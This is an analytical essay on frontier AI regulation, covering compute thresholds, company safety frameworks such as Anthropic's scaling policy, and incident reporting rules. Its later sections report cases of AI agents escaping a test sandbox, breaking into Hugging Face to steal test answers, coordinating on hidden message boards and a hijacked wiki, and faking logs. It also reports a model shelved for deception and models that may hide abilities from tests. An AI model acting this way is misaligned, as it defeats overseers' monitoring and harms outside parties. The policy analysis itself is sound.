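Better algorithms keep letting developers get the same performance from less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute counts only the active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests.

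Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it some of the large model's abilities with relatively little computation. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic data but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the original model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The EU and California both count this compute toward their thresholds, but a modest amount can add a lot of ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later stage of training with a smaller model. Epoch thought that GPT-6 would probably reverse the pattern, so compute may still be a fair guide to ability over several years, even if a new model is sometimes more capable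 than its predecessor with less compute.

A further difficulty arises when a different company does the reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, so a second company could improve the model using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could take a stricter view of a particular case.

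Training compute does not include the compute used to run a model. Many current models give better answers when they can work on a problem for longer, and a user can run many copies at once. The same model could therefore be below a danger level for someone who spends $1 on a question and above it for someone who spends $10,000, and a regulator cannot tell from any figure fixed before training which of them will use it.

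LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) was already reporting in February 2025 that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold.

Leaving a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious mistake than placing a harmless one above it. A harmless model above the threshold causes some wasted work, and its provider has a strong incentive to complain, but nobody has the same incentive to report a dangerous model below it.

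### A fixed number when efficiency triples

Suppose that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability, and that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the rate since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In year 0, the largest run uses 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator sets its threshold at that amount.

| Year | Compute needed to match the year-0 model | Year-0 compute that would match a 10^25 run | Largest run |
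|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

By year 3, a developer can match the model that originally worried the regulator using 1/27 of the compute, which is far below the threshold. The largest training run by then uses 125 times the threshold, and many mid-sized models have also passed it.

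The regulator could fix either problem by moving the threshold, but in opposite directions. It would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep catching the same level of ability, or raise it to around 10^27 to keep catching only the leading models. Whether a threshold is out of date therefore depends on what it is for. It needs to track the leading models if the concern is unfamiliar behaviour in the newest systems, but a fixed level of ability if the concern is help with biological weapons, since a model that can give such help does not become safer when a stronger one exists.

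The AI Act mostly takes the second view, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", as the European Commission puts it. This definition is strange for the chemical and biological dangers that the Code of Practice requires companies to assess.

The tripling is only an assumption. Real gains vary by task, and some appear only in very large training runs. Epoch titled a 2026 article on the subject "The least understood driver of AI progress". A slower rate would still lead to the problem, but later. With a doubling each year, matching the year-0 model in year 3 would take an eighth of the original compute.

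### The dispute over the EU figure

The EU's lawmakers expected the 10^25 threshold to change. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time", and Article 51 requires the Commission to update it "when necessary". The Act does not specify who decides that an update is necessary, or by what date.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. By Epoch's estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have exempted both of Mistral's listed models and nearly all the others. Of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26.

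The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six expert reports on classifying models, one of them about compute thresholds. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This is awkward because a higher compute threshold would leave more models to be identified using those criteria.

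In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. The EU amended the Act in July but left the threshold unchanged, and on 23 November 2026 the Commission's published text of Article 51 still listed it as 10^25.

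There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold unchanged. Companies plan large training runs and product launches well ahead, so they need to know which duties will apply. Frequent changes would also invite repeated lobbying, with every company arguing for a threshold just high enough to exclude its next model. An outdated threshold that is too low does limited damage if providers can contest it and the Commission answers quickly. A stable threshold also gives some protection against fixed dangers that a rising one would gradually stop covering.

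The main drawback is that an AI Office processing hundreds of notifications by 2028 may have little time to examine the few models that matter most, or to search for dangerous ones below the threshold. A compromise would be to keep 10^25 as the point at which a company must notify the Office, but apply the heavier duties only to models that meet a second test.

### What a second test could measure

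Capability is the most direct candidate for a trigger. Article 51 already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the threshold, and tests would catch an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. But tests require a finished or nearly finished model, and their results depend on how well the testers do their work.

Users are easier to count. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but this is only one factor in a designation and does not classify a model automatically. Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, such as manipulation or gradual dependence on AI, but a poor one for weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm. Nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run privately.

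A law could also cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, say $1 billion a year, whichever models it trains. The total would include spending on reinforcement learning, distillation and unreleased models. A spending test would cover well-funded startups that a revenue test misses. Companies could reclassify some of their spending, so the law would need to define AI research carefully. A spending test would also miss a small company that cheaply copies a leading model, and compute thresholds are weakest in that case too.

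## Triggers based on model capabilities and tolerable risk

Regulators and companies can also base a trigger on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. AI companies have done this since 2023 through if-then commitments, promising to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a specified level of ability. Most company safety frameworks now rely on such commitments, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to do something similar.

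### How an if-then commitment works

A company first names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability and states in advance what it will do if a model has it. It might block certain requests, guard the weights more closely or delay the release.

A promise to guard the weights of any model that can design a virus works equally well whether the first such model appears in 2027 or in 2040, so nobody has to predict the date. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on the promise, because someone who thinks no model will ever be able to design a virus should expect the promise to require very little. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies unable to agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond.

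Forecasts are still useful for preparation because some safeguards take a long time to build. But the commitment applies only once a test detects the capability. If the test misses it, the safeguard never takes effect, and the company will believe it has kept its promise.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In May 2024, the 16 developers at the Seoul summit agreed to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks use different names for the levels, such as "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI and "Critical Capability Levels" at Google DeepMind.

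### One threshold, from wording to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the current version on 2 December, includes a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon. It works roughly like this:

1. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
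2. Anthropic runs quick tests of the model's biological knowledge. It has also supported a long laboratory trial.
3. For models at this level, the company maintains a set of protections called ASL-3. Filters known as classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also rewards people who find ways around the filters, and protects the weights against theft.

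Testing has proved difficult. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test does not show that a novice could build a weapon, and the laboratory evidence was ambiguous, partly because stronger models came out before the studies ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 despite this kind of uncertainty.

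In practice, the company acted without a clear test result because it could not rule the ability out. This is a sensible response to a poor test when the safeguard is a filter that sometimes blocks a legitimate biology question. The burden would be much greater if the safeguard were to stop developing the model.

The wording is also vague, since "significantly" is not quantified. Anthropic has tried to be more precise about its next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set this threshold at significant help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The test in the July version is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. This test is clearer and probably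 harder for a model to meet. But the July version also covers disasters only as bad as COVID-19, so it is hard to say whether the policy became stricter or looser overall.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on how much harm is likely, which also depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and what attackers could do without the model.

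Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 0.1% chance of success alone and a 1% chance with a model's full help. If all of them get that help, the model adds 0.9 successful attacks a year. If safeguards stop 95 of them from getting any help, it adds 0.045 a year, or about one every 22 years. The model is equally capable in both cases, so it meets a capability threshold in both or in neither, even though the added risk in the second case is one-twentieth of that in the first.

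The Seoul commitments were about risk, which is what people care about in the end. Company frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds instead, because a developer can at least test its model, whereas nobody has good figures for how many attackers there are or what share of them filters will stop. Capability therefore serves as a proxy for risk, much as training compute serves as a proxy for capability. The proxy fails when the risk changes but the model doesn't, for instance when criminals discover a new way around the filters.

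### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice uses both ideas. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, each signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for the risks it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though signatories may add other measures, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so there is always a higher trigger. For risks other than the four that every signatory must assess, signatories may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

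The company then has to explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and people may defeat the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the example above, a company that believed its safeguards would stop 95% of attackers might assume only 80%, which would quadruple the estimated risk.

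If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before going ahead. This can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, though they may give a range of dates. Unlike the AI Act, the Code names the precautionary principle, citing it as a reason companies should extrapolate from current trends when they look for risks.

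Companies write these criteria themselves, and the AI Office is the main body that can challenge them. A signatory must give the Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, the signatory must also report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Someone within the company must be responsible for "risk assurance", one of four roles discussed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Other outsiders have less influence. A company must state in its framework whether governments or other external actors have a say in the decision to proceed, but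 it can answer that they don't.

Martino Lena objects that value judgements in these documents often look like technical details. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it had to decide how to score tasks that the model refused. It counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This is the cautious choice, but a company that counted them as failures would get a lower score for an identical model. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where companies make such choices. That would make companies easier to compare, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is too much.

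### Why AI developers seldom give a number

Just as US aviation has its one-in-a-billion limit, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors just met it, you would expect a damaged core about every 25 years. People can debate whether that is too often and compare the figure with the actual accident record.

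Nuclear engineers estimate such rates by breaking an accident into smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of two methods for this, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what might happen next. If cooling stops only when two pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 100 uses for unrelated reasons, then cooling stops once in 10,000 uses.

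These methods assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Developers can't do this for a general-purpose model, because people use it for almost anything and it may fail in ways that hide the error. The failures are also correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas two pumps may break for different reasons. An attacker who finds a way around a model's filter can use it many times.

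The Code tells companies to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what those are. They compare two proposals, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One is to build detailed scenarios and estimate how likely and harmful each would be. The other is to use Bayesian networks, which map causes and effects and have probabilities that change as new test results arrive. Experts would still have to supply many of the starting figures, and getting reliable figures from them is hard. For now, the Code allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

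Companies probably also avoid numbers because a developer that announced it would tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe would have to defend that figure to the public and perhaps in court. Outside forecasters proposed the ceiling of 1% a month for each company. A threshold in words is easier to defend but also easier to reinterpret when a valuable product is ready.

### What companies did at their thresholds in 2025 and 2026

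Biology was the first area in which leading developers could no longer rule out that their models had crossed a serious threshold. OpenAI followed Anthropic in July 2025 by applying the safeguards for its "High" level to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic had similar trouble judging models' ability to do AI research. Its policy at the time required a written case about the dangers of a model with goals of its own once a model could fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised for models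 at this level.

Developers can also restrict who gets a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, as explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This keeps the model's cybersecurity and biology abilities available to people who need them for defence or medicine, provided that Anthropic vets applicants well.

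OpenAI went further in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

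The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, not a new dangerous ability, so a threshold based only on capability might not have stopped the release. OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a major launch for safety reasons, even with competitors close behind. But OpenAI judged the model against its own standard and published no pass mark, so outsiders could not tell how badly the model had failed or whether the company would apply the same standard next time.

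### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's policy has the longest history of any of these frameworks, and the company has revised it repeatedly.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | More capable models require stricter safeguards, and Anthropic will pause if it cannot provide them |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well below a threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests; full assessments at least every six months instead of three |
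| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Unilateral commitment to pause dropped; safety roadmap and regular risk reports added |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | AI research threshold clarified; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
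| May 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons rewritten |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations, which are more demanding, on its own.

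Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report from the think tank RAND, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

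Its main argument was that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe if others continued. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

If one company pauses, the total risk could rise, depending on how the others respond. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 27%. If one stops, the total falls to 19%, unless stopping changes the risk from the other two. Stopping would increase the total only if it raised each remaining company's risk above 14.6%. That might happen if the company that stopped had been supplying most of the safety research, or if its best engineers moved to a careless rival. Nobody has measured these effects, so the possibility doesn't show that pausing is generally a mistake.

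Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies when there are several close competitors and at least one is careless, the situation that people who worry about a race mostly have in mind.

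### The critics and the defence

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

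*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so it did not break the letter of its policy. But the commitment was weaker than many people had believed, since the company could withdraw it just when it became hard to keep.

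The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them "a rare coalition". They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

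"Quietly" is an odd word for the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better fits some smaller revisions, such as the May 2025 change to a footnote about insiders, made the same month the ASL-3 protections took effect. But the central complaint is correct, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop in some situations where it used to.

Amodei defends Anthropic's broader strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that other companies become much more interested in adopting a particular safety practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. This is his own impression and is hard to check from outside, though companies do compete hard for the same researchers.

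On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards, and Amodei said he might extend the delay in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). News accounts differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training. Either way, Anthropic was willing to slow down alone, nine months after it had stopped promising to. But its leaders now decide when to slow down and when the work is good enough to continue.

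### Different thresholds and unreliable tests

Companies set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, and doubled progress to an 81-fold increase. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest threshold for this danger at about five times the 2024 pace of progress, with a lower threshold for models that work like a capable research assistant. A threefold speedup caused by AI would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's highest one.

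Some variety in thresholds is useful while nobody knows the right level, because companies and regulators can compare the results. However, a careless company is free to choose a threshold that its models won't reach for years.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was small in that case. But a determined user will try these techniques, and others may add tools after release that make the model more capable than it was when tested.

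Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because more tests of the same kind might not reveal their hidden abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Companies can respond by treating an inconclusive test as if it had found the ability. If they always did, safeguards would apply unless a company could show that its model lacked the ability, which is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle.

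### The coordination gap

Mengesha thinks that companies will keep making fewer and weaker commitments than society needs, because caution benefits everyone but puts the company that slows down at a disadvantage. Precise triggers also reduce a company's freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, players must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though they would prefer to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position if they cannot tell how close a dangerous threshold is or what their competitors will do when they reach it.

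Company frameworks also focus on preventing harm and contain little about what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself. The developer, cloud companies and governments might all have to act, but they could end up not discussing how until the emergency is under way.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, which would publish scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. This would make it expensive to abandon a promise, a penalty the existing frameworks mostly lack. But someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and Anthropic's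 experience with biology tests suggests that this would often be disputed. Companies might respond by filing plans with vague triggers or very high thresholds.

Defenders of the company frameworks can point to results. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and says some other companies have introduced similar ones. It also sees the frameworks as a model for the laws in California and New York and for the EU Code. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They can still raise their own thresholds, but they must justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

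## Incident reports, evaluations and audits

A company's promise to follow its safety framework is more useful if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it. Regulators also need to know, before a disaster happens, whether the dangers described in those frameworks are getting closer. They depend on companies to report incidents and warning signs, and on outside experts to test models and inspect the companies' work.

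### Why a clean record says little

Governments have been writing rules for frontier models for about three years, and in that time no AI system has caused a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of three years without one is (1 − p)^3, which is 5% when p is 63%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore does not exclude a yearly risk as high as 63%.

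| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk the record cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

This is no reason to believe that the risk is 63%, because you would also expect three clean years if the risk were one in a million. The calculation makes the record seem more informative than it is, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year even though the models change.

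Near misses are more common than disasters, so regulators can learn from them sooner. If AI agents escape from test environments 20 times in a year, and one escape in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk from escapes is about 2%. Nobody knows what fraction of real escapes would lead to a catastrophe. A count of escapes can still show whether they are becoming more frequent, although it also rises when companies look harder for them or become more willing to report them. The details of each escape can show which safeguards failed.

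### SB 53 as a way to gather evidence

California's SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The aim is to ease the evidence dilemma by producing facts that later laws can be based on.

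Some opponents of precautionary regulation accept mandated transparency. The American Enterprise Institute published criticism of precautionary rules for AI in 2024. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Besides publishing safety frameworks, companies must give the state two kinds of information. The law, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers to report any critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of the risks from internal use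 every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they have chosen another reasonable schedule, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The incident report can be very brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, but anonymity may be hard to preserve. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified only two companies publicly known to count as frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one.

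SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on ordinary employment law.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. They want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when nobody is hurt. The other category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

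### Reporting rules in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does. From January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report one. A short deadline means earlier reports, but the company may know little about the incident by then. If a full report would distract staff from containing the problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later.

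The EU's rules come closer to that. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports limits of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

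After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories must include, such as the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. They must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and databases, and give users a way to report them. California's requirement of a "short and plain statement" is much less demanding.

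### The summer of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested these rules. The best documented began when OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 joined the attack.

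Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company did this days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI found the message board, wiped it and closed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI conceded in a later technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A regulator would want to hear about this kind of near miss. If the company had reported the first message board, somebody might have asked whether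 the model that built it was still running.

Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Another case from earlier in the year emerged in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks.

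No regulator found the problem in any of these cases. Hugging Face noticed its breach because it was the victim, the researchers noticed the wiki, and the public learned of the others because companies chose to disclose them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog post.

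### Would the laws have required a report?

California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt, so the breach could qualify only as deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that it arguably did not qualify, partly because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

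That doubt shrank in late August, when investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover its test, although KQED says it does.

It is harder to say whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt it, since the damage was limited and far removed from mass casualties. One could argue in reply that hundreds of agents escaping, covering their tracks and attacking another company is about as clear a warning as anyone could expect without a disaster. Either way, the condition is badly designed, because a company has to decide how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before reporting it, when the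 purpose of reporting is to help the government find that out.

Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. The exemption leaves a large gap in any case, because developers run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters points out that independent aviation accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

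OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. It is also unclear which rule, if any, required the report, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

| Regime | Main reporting rule | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state office said no report was due; the definition leaves room to disagree |
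| New York | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Law not yet in effect; same definition as California |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents, from January 2027 | Law not yet in effect; same definition as California |
| EU | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Probably exempt as testing before release |

A reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never owe a report. Better monitoring is expensive, and it's hard even for companies that want it. If a system that reads agents' reasoning raises a false alarm in one run out of 1,000, staff will have 10,000 false alarms to check after ten million runs.

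California can also subpoena companies for information, but this is useful only once the state knows there is something to ask about. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and then sued the company. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the lawsuit blames a lack of safeguards for the attack.

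### Outside evaluators and their terms

Incident reports depend on what a company notices and admits. An outside evaluator can look for problems the company has missed or would rather not discuss, but only if the company gives the evaluator enough access.

Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are publicly funded and have no product to sell, but their access to AI models has mostly depended on developers' goodwill, as did the EU's until its enforcement powers began in August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI offering the Commission access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model.

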